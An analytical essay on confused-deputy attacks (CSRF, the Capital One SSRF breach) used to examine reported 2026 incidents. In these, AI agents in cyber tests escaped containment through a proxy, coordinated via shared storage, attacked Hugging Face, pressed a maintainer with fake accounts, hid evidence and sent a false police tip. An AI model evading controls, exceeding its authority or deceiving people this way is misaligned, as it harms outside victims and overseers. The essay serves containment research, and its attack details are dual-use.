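When someone logs in to a website, the site usually gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the user on later visits. The browser attaches the cookie to every request it sends to that site, and traditionally did so even when a page on another site had caused the request. A malicious page could therefore make a visitor's browser send a request to the visitor's bank. If the visitor had logged in to the bank, the request would carry a valid cookie, and the bank would have no obvious reason to refuse it.

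The malicious site has no access to the bank account and may never exchange packets with the bank. The browser connects to the bank with the user's access. As with a redirect, one site causes a client to contact another, but the user may see nothing happen.

Researchers found the problem on large sites. In 2006, Netflix had weaknesses that could have let an outsider change a customer's shipping address or login details. ING Direct's online bank was open to unauthorised money transfers. On YouTube in 2008, an outsider could have carried out nearly any action a user could.

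In a CSRF attack, the attacker normally cannot read the site's reply, which goes to the user's browser. The attacker therefore cannot use CSRF to steal data directly, but can still cause a transfer or a change of address. Similarly, an agent may still be able to affect an unlisted system even if the operator can show that no information comes back to the agent from that system.

A flaw in µTorrent, a file-sharing program, supports METR's caution that a read-only rule does not control what a host does with a request. By convention, a request to read a page should not change anything on the server, yet µTorrent's control panel accepted important changes through read requests. The panel was available only on the user's own computer, but the user's browser could reach it, so a malicious page could use the browser to change the administrator's password.

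Websites responded by putting a secret, unpredictable value in their own forms and rejecting any request that arrived without it. Pages on other sites normally cannot read the value, so they cannot supply it. This works, but each site has to apply it to every action that matters. Browser makers later added a setting that lets a site exclude its cookies from requests that other sites start. Those requests then no longer carry the user's access automatically, which addresses the ambient authority that Miller and colleagues blamed for confused deputies.

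Unlike these two remedies, some browser extensions restrict which sites a browser may contact. They block requests from one site to another unless the user has approved them. This can prevent the attack, but it also interferes with many ordinary websites, because pages routinely load pictures, fonts and programs from other sites.

### The Capital One breach

In March 2019, an intruder copied personal data from Capital One, a large American bank. The bank estimated that the theft affected roughly 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. Most had applied for its credit cards between 2005 and early 2019. The data included about 140,000 US Social Security numbers, 80,000 linked bank account numbers and a million Canadian Social Insurance Numbers. The bank learned of the problem on 17 July, nearly four months after the theft, when an outside researcher reported it.

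Capital One kept the data on servers and storage that it rented from AWS. It had placed a web application firewall, a program that inspects incoming web requests and is supposed to stop harmful ones, in front of some of its servers. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2021), the intruder looked for AWS customers whose misconfigured firewalls let outside commands reach their servers.

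The firewall could act as the intruder's deputy because of how AWS supplies credentials. Programs on a rented server often need credentials for other AWS services, such as storage. To save customers from copying passwords onto each server, AWS runs a metadata service that gives temporary credentials to software on that server. Only software on the server can contact it. Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019) explains that the intruder got the misconfigured firewall to relay requests to this service. Because the requests came from the server itself, the service returned the firewall's credentials, which the firewall passed back to the intruder.

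The intruder's next steps depended on the permissions of the firewall's account. The indictment describes credentials for accounts with permission to view and copy stored data. A program that inspects web requests probably doesn't need to read fourteen years of card applications.

After that, the intruder no longer needed the deputy, because the credentials worked directly with AWS's storage service. This made the attack worse than a typical FTP bounce, where the caller had to go through the server for each connection. But because the intruder now had to connect to the storage service directly, an egress filter could still have mattered. An agent under a strict allowlist might induce a permitted server to reveal credentials, but it could not use them at an unlisted storage service without finding another deputy.

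The intruder was Paige Thompson, a former AWS engineer, whom a jury convicted in 2022. The Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (2025), an appeal court's opinion on her sentence, puts the number of affected Americans at 98 million. The court found that she obtained credentials from at least 200 organisations and stole data from at least 30. It does not explain the difference, but notes that she could download data only where the credentials permitted it. Some of the other organisations may have avoided theft because they had given the exposed account less access. Estimates of the damage range from the court's figure of at least $40 million to the more than $250 million that a US Attorney gave in the Justice Department's *Former hacker sentenced for stealing computer power to mine cryptocurrency*.

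### Who was responsible?

Capital One's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), focused more on how the bank had moved to the cloud than on the firewall setting. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020), whose findings the bank neither admitted nor denied, dates the failure to around 2015, when the bank did not set up effective processes for assessing risk before the move. The bank also lacked proper network security controls, adequate protection against data loss and an effective way to handle alerts. Its internal auditors missed many of the weaknesses, and its board did not act effectively on some of the concerns they did raise.

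The OCC (2020) fined Capital One $80 million and ordered it to improve the security of its network perimeter, prevent and detect the unauthorised release of sensitive data, and list and test its cloud controls. The bank also had to give the regulator a risk assessment before making any major technology change. A similar rule could have helped Tymshare before it gave Hardy's compiler new access. The OCC later ended the order after finding that the bank no longer needed the extra oversight, according to American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach*.

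US Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren thought AWS should share the blame. In a letter quoted in *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, from Wyden's office, they argued that AWS knew or should have known about the danger of SSRF and had failed to act. They said Google had built protections into its cloud service in 2013, and Microsoft had done the same in 2017.

AWS rejected this. CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services In Capital One* quotes an earlier letter from the company's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, who wrote that SSRF "was not the primary factor". Schmidt blamed the misconfigured firewall and permissions that were "likely broader than intended". In AWS's view, once past the firewall, the intruder could have used several other methods instead of SSRF.

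AWS and the senators disagreed more about blame than about what happened. If AWS was right that other methods would have worked, a safer metadata service might not have protected Capital One, but narrower permissions would have limited the loss whichever method the intruder used. The senators also had a point, because many customers had the same problem. A provider that can make a common mistake less harmful for all its customers at once will probably prevent more thefts than it would by advising each of them.

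### Hardening the metadata service

Later in 2019, AWS released a second version of the metadata service. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* describes its protections against several kinds of accidental deputy. With this version, software must first request a temporary token, using a type of request that misconfigured firewalls rarely relay. The service refuses to issue a token if the request carries a label that forwarding programs commonly add. By default, the reply containing the token cannot travel beyond the server, so a machine accidentally set up as a router will not pass it on.

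All of these checks look for signs that the request came through an intermediary. The old service relied on only local software being able to contact it, but a firewall that relays requests is also local software. In MITRE's definition, a confused deputy fails to preserve information about a request's original source. The new version recovers some of that information by inference, but AWS says only that it protects against the "vast majority" of SSRF flaws and open firewalls. Customers can also have their storage refuse credentials that came from the old version.

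AWS could not simply remove the behaviour, because the metadata service exists to give credentials to local software. The new version still gives credentials to legitimate programs on the server, so an intruder who has taken full control of the server can also get them by running a program there. The remaining protection in that case is to limit the account's permissions or to have no such account on the server.

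AWS called the first version "fully secure" and left it on by default alongside the second so that existing software would keep working. Customers had to turn it off themselves, and Datadog Security Labs, the research arm of a monitoring company, found them "unfortunately slow" to do so. In November 2023, AWS announced that new server types would support only the second version, though customers could still turn the first back on during the transition (InfoQ, 2023).

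### Where the lasting fixes were made

In all three cases, the fixes that lasted changed the deputy or the access it held. FTP servers stopped connecting to third parties, and browsers stopped attaching cookies to some requests. After the Capital One breach, AWS made it harder for a relaying program to obtain credentials. OpenBSD's changes and the secret values in web forms altered the receiving system, but they also reduced the deputy's access, since that system no longer accepted a request just because the deputy had sent it.

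Nobody solved these problems by restricting the callers, who could be anyone on the internet. The operator of an AI agent, by contrast, controls the caller completely but may have little control over the deputies. With an allowlist, the operator can only keep or remove each deputy. If the agent needs a deputy, the operator has to either persuade its owner to change it or put another filter around it.

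Optional fixes can take years. CERT/CC was still revising its list of vendors' FTP fixes in July 2002, more than four years after the advisory. Even though AWS owned its metadata service, it took about as long to make the safer version the default on new types of server.

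## What went wrong in OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation?

OpenAI's agents reached the public internet through a package proxy and, in July 2026, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was better placed than most operators to deal with a risky deputy, because it ran both the agents and the proxy. It was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI ran these tests without the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its public products, because it wanted to see the most the models could do.

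The agents had no internet access of their own, but they exploited flaws in the proxy to make it send requests "on their behalf", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### The direct route stayed closed

On the night of 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox, as another agent had done earlier that day. It then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the attempt. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agent got online through the proxy instead.

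The egress filter therefore worked even against an agent that had already broken out of its container. This supports the usual advice to enforce network rules from outside the machine they apply to.

### May and June

The first known attempt to get out through the proxy came on 8 May, during training. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it could not reach them, so OpenAI had unintentionally set an impossible task. The agent tried and failed to make the proxy contact outside systems, and left a file on the proxy in the process.

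Four days later, another agent needed a missing file and left a note on the proxy asking if any other agent had it. More agents found these notes and added their own, and the proxy became an unofficial message board.

Agents first reached the internet through the proxy on 26 May, partly by using information from the message board. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.

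Agents also misused another deputy besides the proxy that day. OpenAI had given some training runs web access through WebCache, a service meant to give agents controlled access to web content. Agents in one of those runs found Hugging Face access tokens that their owners had exposed online and used them to create material on Hugging Face's site, including a small relay for further requests. WebCache had therefore also let agents change things on an outside site. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July attack.

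On 26 June, agents used a different flaw to gain administrator control of the proxy. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the proxy as a message board and as a route to other machines, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents kept using the proxy heavily for another week, until the traffic knocked it offline late on 4 July. After an alert on 5 July, responders discovered the takeover and shut down the proxy.

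### Two days after the repair

OpenAI had a rebuilt proxy online early on 6 July. Over those two days, it removed the login that many agents had shared, blocked the known vulnerable functions and restricted the types of request agents could make. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new proxy failed that afternoon. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the proxy's developer, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

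At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent reached a public bug-tracking site through the rebuilt proxy. This was about 47 hours after the repair, and the tests were not running for most of that time. In the transcripts METR later studied, the first agents of the new round started only about three hours before the breach.

The repair closed the routes OpenAI knew about, but agents could still contact the proxy, and the proxy could still contact the internet. None of the changes OpenAI lists for those two days limited which outside hosts the proxy could reach. The repair did not change the worst-case bound from the earlier worked example, and the agents got around it by finding one more flaw with the same effect.

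Fixing single paths is a particularly weak defence when many agents are searching at once. Suppose that each of 20,000 agents independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a new route. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000 ≈ 86%

These figures are illustrative, but OpenAI did launch at least tens of thousands of agents in this round of tests. The agents could share what they found, so if one succeeded, the rest could benefit.

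Rebuilding the proxy also erased the message board, but agents had built a new one by the afternoon of 8 July. According to OpenAI, these agents came from a model trained while the old board and the internet route were available. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the start of that training to 11 June, more than two weeks after the first successful escape. Erasing the messages did not undo whatever the model had learned from using them.

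A strict limit on the proxy's own connections might have closed this route and others like it. But agents also took over the rebuilt proxy on 13 July, so something other than the proxy would have had to enforce the limit.

### From the proxy to Hugging Face

Once online, the agents could use other people's systems as intermediaries. On 9 July, they took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the public. The application gave them more flexible internet access than the proxy did, and they used it as a base for the attack. Fortune (2026) reports that Modal's own infrastructure "was not compromised in any way".

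On 10 July, an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. Early the next morning, an agent uploaded a dataset that caused one of Hugging Face's servers to disclose confidential information, including credentials for the company's own systems. The server was supposed to process users' datasets, so this was a case of a more privileged system acting on stored material.

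By that afternoon, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one process to administrator access across several groups of machines. They eventually ran commands on 41 servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. On 12 July the proxy relayed a large private file of benchmark data back into OpenAI's environment.

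| Intermediary | Whose access it used | What it did for the agents | Why this was possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package proxy | The proxy's | Sent requests to outside sites and returned the replies | Flaws in its software |
| Application hosted on Modal | The application's | Ran the agents' programs and relayed their traffic | Its owner had left it exposed |
| Public web utilities | Each utility's | Fetched pages and held data | They worked as designed |
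| Accounts on other services | The account holders' | Stored data and relayed traffic | Someone had exposed the logins |
| Hugging Face's data servers | Hugging Face's | Disclosed credentials, then ran the agents' commands | Flaws in how they processed datasets |

OpenAI controlled only the first of these. The web utilities, which included screenshot services and sites for sharing text, are open to anyone, and OpenAI found no sign that the agents had compromised them. An agent with open internet access can use a practically unlimited number of such deputies. OpenAI's best chance to prevent all of this was at the proxy.

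### How separate runs became one attack

Each agent was supposed to work alone. The main evidence of what happened instead is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices, working from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board.

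Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

METR looked at 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% took part. Only a small minority of the agents in the tests were on the board, and most apparently never found it.

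The agents did not need a network connection between their sandboxes to exchange messages because they could all read from and write to the same proxy. In May they built the message board with the login that OpenAI had given them for installing packages, without exploiting any flaw. After OpenAI withdrew that login, they could still leave messages using the basic access needed to install packages. The proxy's storage worked like Bishop and Snyder's shared mailbox, and a map of connections between sandboxes would have shown the agents as isolated.

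Credentials found by one agent became available to hundreds. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help others. METR judged that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. A test of one agent in one sandbox would have underestimated what these agents could do together.

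Shared storage also connected runs that took place at different times. On 19 July, agents based on a different research model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in the proxy's storage, and used them to regain administrator control.

In another case, an agent replaced a trusted software image in the proxy's storage with its own version, so that a machine requesting the original might run that version instead. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran the replacement.

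### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion carried out "end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", but the company did not yet know which model the system used. Hugging Face had used its own language models to sort security alerts and reconstruct events. It found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets its users download.

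Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July, according to an extract posted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. It used logs recovered from a machine the agents had used, so there may have been other actions.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the proxy. By then, agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research infrastructure, where they read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI began stopping the tests that day.

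On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack, which, Willison recounts, was how OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the proxy's host name in its investigation, so the victim's records pointed to the intermediary, as with FTP bounce.

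Early on 12 July, a large share of OpenAI's agents stopped running at about the same moment, including the ones coordinating the attack on Hugging Face. METR does not know why, and OpenAI did not knowingly do anything to end the attack. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

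### Unknown flaws or a trusted service?

OpenAI's first statements emphasised a "zero-day", a software flaw unknown to its developer. JFrog's product did have serious flaws. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) notes that a later version's release notes list eight that JFrog credits to OpenAI, although OpenAI's models found some of these during the review that followed.

Unknown flaws explain how the agents got through the proxy, but not why getting through it was enough to reach the internet. They also don't explain the original message board, which required no flaw. OpenAI could have assumed that software this large contained unreported flaws, and that agents assigned to exploit flaws might find them.

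The Stack, a technology news site, put more weight on the design. On 1 July, an OpenAI engineer had given a public talk on protecting the company's systems from agents by running each sandbox in a small virtual machine. The Stack argued that while OpenAI was strengthening the sandbox, nobody paid enough attention to the proxy that led out of it. OpenAI's technical report, published later, shows that agents also took over the virtual machines around their sandboxes. But the outbound controls still blocked direct connections, so the proxy remains the better explanation for how the agents got online.

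Jason Keirstead of the security company LangGuard AI told The Stack that a live proxy was "entirely unnecessary" for downloading packages. People or other agents could have put the packages in a read-only store, like the one in the last row of the worked example. Keirstead's claim is probably too strong for OpenAI's research as a whole, because its training tasks vary widely. The claim is more persuasive for ExploitGym, which has a fixed set of 898 tasks.

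SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written for security staff shortly after the first disclosures, calls the escape "a classic containment failure". The basic weakness was old, but earlier attackers could rarely have hundreds of workers trying to exploit it at once without rest.

OpenAI has largely accepted the design explanation. Its new rule for high-risk agents forbids "direct or transitive" internet access, except through a cached service for specific needs. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the rule covers the agents' authority as well as their permissions, which makes it much harder to enforce.

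### Missed warnings and model behaviour

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the alert on 27 June and the observations a month earlier. On 26 August, OpenAI wrote in its technical report that these early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a shorter summary that they "should have". OpenAI also says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Responders had identified the board in June, so the problem was at least partly that this information did not reach those leaders.

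OpenAI already had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is plausible because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but the estimate is somewhat optimistic because OpenAI had improved the software using examples from the incident.

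After the warning on 5 July, OpenAI shut down the proxy, investigated, repaired the known flaws and restarted the tests. Agents had internet access again within hours of the restart. If staff had responded the same way to the May or June warnings, the agents might just have found the next flaw sooner. Those earlier warnings would have been most useful if OpenAI had responded by cutting the proxy off from the internet or keeping the tests paused.

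The remaining explanation is the models' behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the incident mainly as a security problem. By September it attributed the intrusion to models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. It had found that training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings when the intended tools did not work. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but carried on, while others refused to take part.

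Better-behaved models would have prevented the attack, even with the same flawed proxy. But containment is supposed to protect outsiders when a model behaves badly, so bad behaviour cannot explain why it failed. OpenAI had also deliberately removed some of the usual safeguards, so containment depended more on the sandbox and network controls. The trusted proxy is the best of the four explanations for why containment failed. The flaws let the agents exploit that trust, and the slow response gave them time to do so.

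### Where the accounts disagree

OpenAI's account of the escape changed over the summer. On 21 July, OpenAI wrote that the models had exploited the proxy and then moved through its research network until they "reached a node with Internet access". In the August account, the proxy sent requests to the internet for them. The July account suggests that OpenAI needed better barriers between its machines, but under the August account those barriers would not have helped, because the agents could get online through a service they already had permission to contact.

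The date of the first success is also unclear. In its timeline, OpenAI describes the 26 May request as the first to use the proxy as a relay to arbitrary outside hosts, but also lists a "first" request to an arbitrary destination on 4 June. OpenAI does not explain the difference, but its narrative and August summary both support the May date.

OpenAI and METR disagree more substantially about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said in July that the agents wanted the test solutions, and its technical report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal answers. METR found that within hours of setting up the main message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags. According to METR, they expected an automated scorer to reject flags obtained in the wrong way, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did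 not check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have submitted the ones they already had.

METR's findings have limits. It did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the repairs, and it saw only one transcript from before the proxy was rebuilt. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says it noted any removals that mattered to its conclusions. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though agents based on the same model had joined the attack. METR found that these analysis agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the perspective of the agents they were studying.

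OpenAI is the only source for most of what is public about May, June and the failed repair. Forlini reports that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents, but METR reports that OpenAI instructed them to use only the specified flaw in each task.

California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab". Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports the state's further allegation that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents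 it knew about. These are allegations, but the lawsuit may reveal internal records from the weeks that METR did not examine.

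## Which other AI incidents are of the same kind?

Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and AISI reported that agents in other tests had also acted against real organisations and people. OpenAI's models had broken through a sandbox, whereas Anthropic's had an open internet connection from the start because of a mistake in setting up the tests. Press accounts often treat all these incidents as the same kind of event. Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue*, an interview with the Harvard computer scientist James Mickens, opens by saying that both companies' models broke through a sandbox.

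An incident is evidence about the limits of egress filters only if a filter was working at the time or a working filter would have made little difference. To sort the cases, we need to know whether a filter was in place, whether it worked, and which system or person caused the effect outside the network.

### Irregular's open connection

According to Semafor, models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all compromised outside organisations during tests run by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models for their developers before release. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden flag. The models had internet access, although their instructions said they did not.

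Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents the company found when it searched 141,006 of its own test runs in July. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident, from January, and a search of about 481 million transcripts turned up nothing else as severe.

In the most damaging case, Irregular had invented a target company whose name happened to match a real web domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and broke into it, gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models also attacked a real website because of a matching name. In another of Anthropic's incidents, a research model that could not reach its target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.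 It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* helps explain why nobody noticed sooner. Such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs of a hacking test are normally full of suspicious activity. Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. The accounts may differ because Irregular is counting only the mistaken company name.

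The three models in Anthropic's July report connected directly to their victims, which an egress filter is supposed to prevent. CPO Magazine points out that none of them tried to hack the testing partner's infrastructure to reach the internet, as OpenAI's models had. Anthropic believes that isolating the test environments as intended would have prevented all four of its incidents.

One of the four also involved an intermediary, though only after the model was already online. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting the simulated company's machines to install it. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the company's credentials to a collection point the model had set up, and the model used them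 to get into one of the company's databases.

Mythos 5 had no information about the company when it published the package. The scanner fetched the package and ran it with the scanner's own access, so this part of the attack worked through stored material, like the upload to Hugging Face. If Irregular had blocked everything except PyPI but allowed uploads to it, the scanner could still have installed the package. But Mythos 5 would have struggled to publish it, because it needed an email address from another site to register with PyPI. It also could not have used the stolen credentials directly. A read-only rule like the one in METR's Hawk would probably have stopped the upload.

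### The software maintainer

In its July test, AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents needed it to download tools, and that AISI wanted to see what they could do under conditions similar to a human attacker's. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters for dangerous cyber activity. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

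AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks, for 122 runs. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. These came from nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. It submitted a pull request, a proposed change that a project maintainer has to approve. It then created fake accounts and used them to press a maintainer to accept it. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change.

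This case is relevant because the maintainer's position was close to that of Hardy's compiler, even though there was no filter for the agent to get around and AISI says this "was not a case of a model escaping". Mythos 5 could propose a change to the project but needed the maintainer to make it. If the fake accounts had convinced the maintainer, the code would have entered the project with the maintainer's access, and GitHub would have had no reason to block it. The computers of people who installed the new version could then have run the code with their own access. Of the four conditions in *Proof-of-Continuity*, only the last was missing, because the maintainer did not act on the request.

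Unlike a compiler, a person can ask who is writing and refuse for reasons nobody specified in advance. But people also get tired and trust the wrong accounts, which vendors can't fix with a patch. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

An ordinary egress filter could not have determined whether to allow the request. A filter that checks addresses or host names would have recorded a connection to GitHub, which a programming agent has many good reasons to contact. A proxy that decrypts traffic could have detected a pull request, but the packets did not contain the facts needed to judge it, namely that the code was malicious, that the supportive comments came from fake accounts, and that the maintainer had no part in the exercise. The approval would have come from the maintainer's computer, which was outside AISI's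 control.

A filter can forbid posting altogether, as Hawk's does by blocking changes to GitHub repositories. Such a rule would have stopped this pull request, but it would also stop every legitimate one, so an operator cannot use it for an agent whose job is to contribute code or answer email.

AISI's network monitoring did help end the incident. The agent had used Tor, a network that relays traffic to disguise its origin, to get past some restrictions on GitHub. An alert about data leaving through Tor led AISI to the activity on 28 July, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour.

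Separate runs could also help each other through GitHub. One agent left public messages there offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public view. As with OpenAI's package proxy, agents in separate sandboxes could share material through a service they could all reach, though here the agents came from competing developers.

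### Could the agent make the judgement instead?

If a filter cannot tell whether a maintainer is part of an exercise, the operator might hope that the agent can. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether Mythos 5 could, replaying the incident for AISI without internet access. They stopped the transcript just before the agent submitted the malicious code and edited the summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let it continue, with simulated responses to its actions, or asked it about the situation.

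After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with 16 edits, it continued attacking in every sample. When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file.

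Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers just asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5 and two other Claude models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

Anthropic's replays of its own incidents gave a similar result for Mythos 5, which stopped only when given unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often once the transcript contained clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so at least some models respond to such information. But an operator cannot rely on the agent to make judgements that the filter cannot. Järviniemi and colleagues consider it essential that models be unable to cause harm outside the test even if they try.

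### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), concerns websites that agents reached during more ordinary work. It sorts the cases into four groups. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms it should not have, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits in its page-fetching tool.

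In the best-known case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on a test in which it had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote in the form that it might have information and said it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description of the culprit.

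Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). In a separate case, a Claude model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before the last step, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

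A browsing agent can cause outside effects by submitting a form, because the website acts on what it receives. The agent sends text to a site it is allowed to visit. The site saves the text in its records and may also email it to staff or pass it to another system. The agent doesn't have or need access to those records or that mailbox. In Philadelphia, the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. If it had forwarded the tip, an officer might have spent time looking for a suspect nobody had seen.

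Filtering by host name does not help here, because the page and its form can belong to the same site. An allowlist of approved sites would have made little sense for a test on randomly selected pages. A rule against submissions would have blocked most forms, but it would also have prevented many harmless tasks. It would also have missed some changes because, as µTorrent's control panel showed, some sites make changes in response to requests meant only for reading.

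The link-shortening cases are closer to the main argument because the agent's requests were already technically restricted. A shortening service redirects the client from a short address to a longer one, so a fetching tool that checks only the first address can reach a blocked address on the agent's behalf, while the outside service works as designed. Anthropic gives few details of its October cases, to protect the organisations involved, so those cases are weaker evidence than the OpenAI incident.

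In the cases involving software flaws and restricted data, Claude made a permitted server do something its owner did not intend. The effect was on that server, and the cases do not show that Claude used it to reach anything further.

### How serious were they?

Anthropic says its October cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than those in Irregular's tests. The Philadelphia police learned of the tip on 7 October, more than eleven weeks after the model sent it, and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The two statements are compatible, because Anthropic was describing the result and the police were also concerned about what could have happened. The result was minor in large part because of the website's spam filter.

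Anthropic changed its mind about the Irregular tests. In July it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. In September it withdrew that view because it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. After further analysis, it found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless about possible harm. Irregular maintains that the mistaken company name shows nothing notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour, because the real site was poorly secured and most leading models could have broken into it. This is a good argument about capability, but it doesn't explain why some models carried on after recognising that a target was real.

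AISI found no real-world harm from its own incident, but wrote that it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. It also urged caution because there were few events and faulty instructions in some runs had led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) says that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluation work only around the start of October. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic also regards Mythos 5's conduct in the test as severe.

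The Irregular incidents did more damage, but the conduct in AISI's test was in some ways worse because agents hid evidence and coordinated with other agents. Anthropic found no attempt to do either in Irregular's tests.

Mickens finds the incidents "quite concerning" and supports regulation, but notes that the public cannot verify the companies' accounts. He adds that some security researchers suspect AI companies publish such reports partly to advertise their models' capabilities. That suspicion is weaker for AISI, because it is a government body with no model to sell, and for the false tip, because the police found it in the website's records.

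### Sorting the cases

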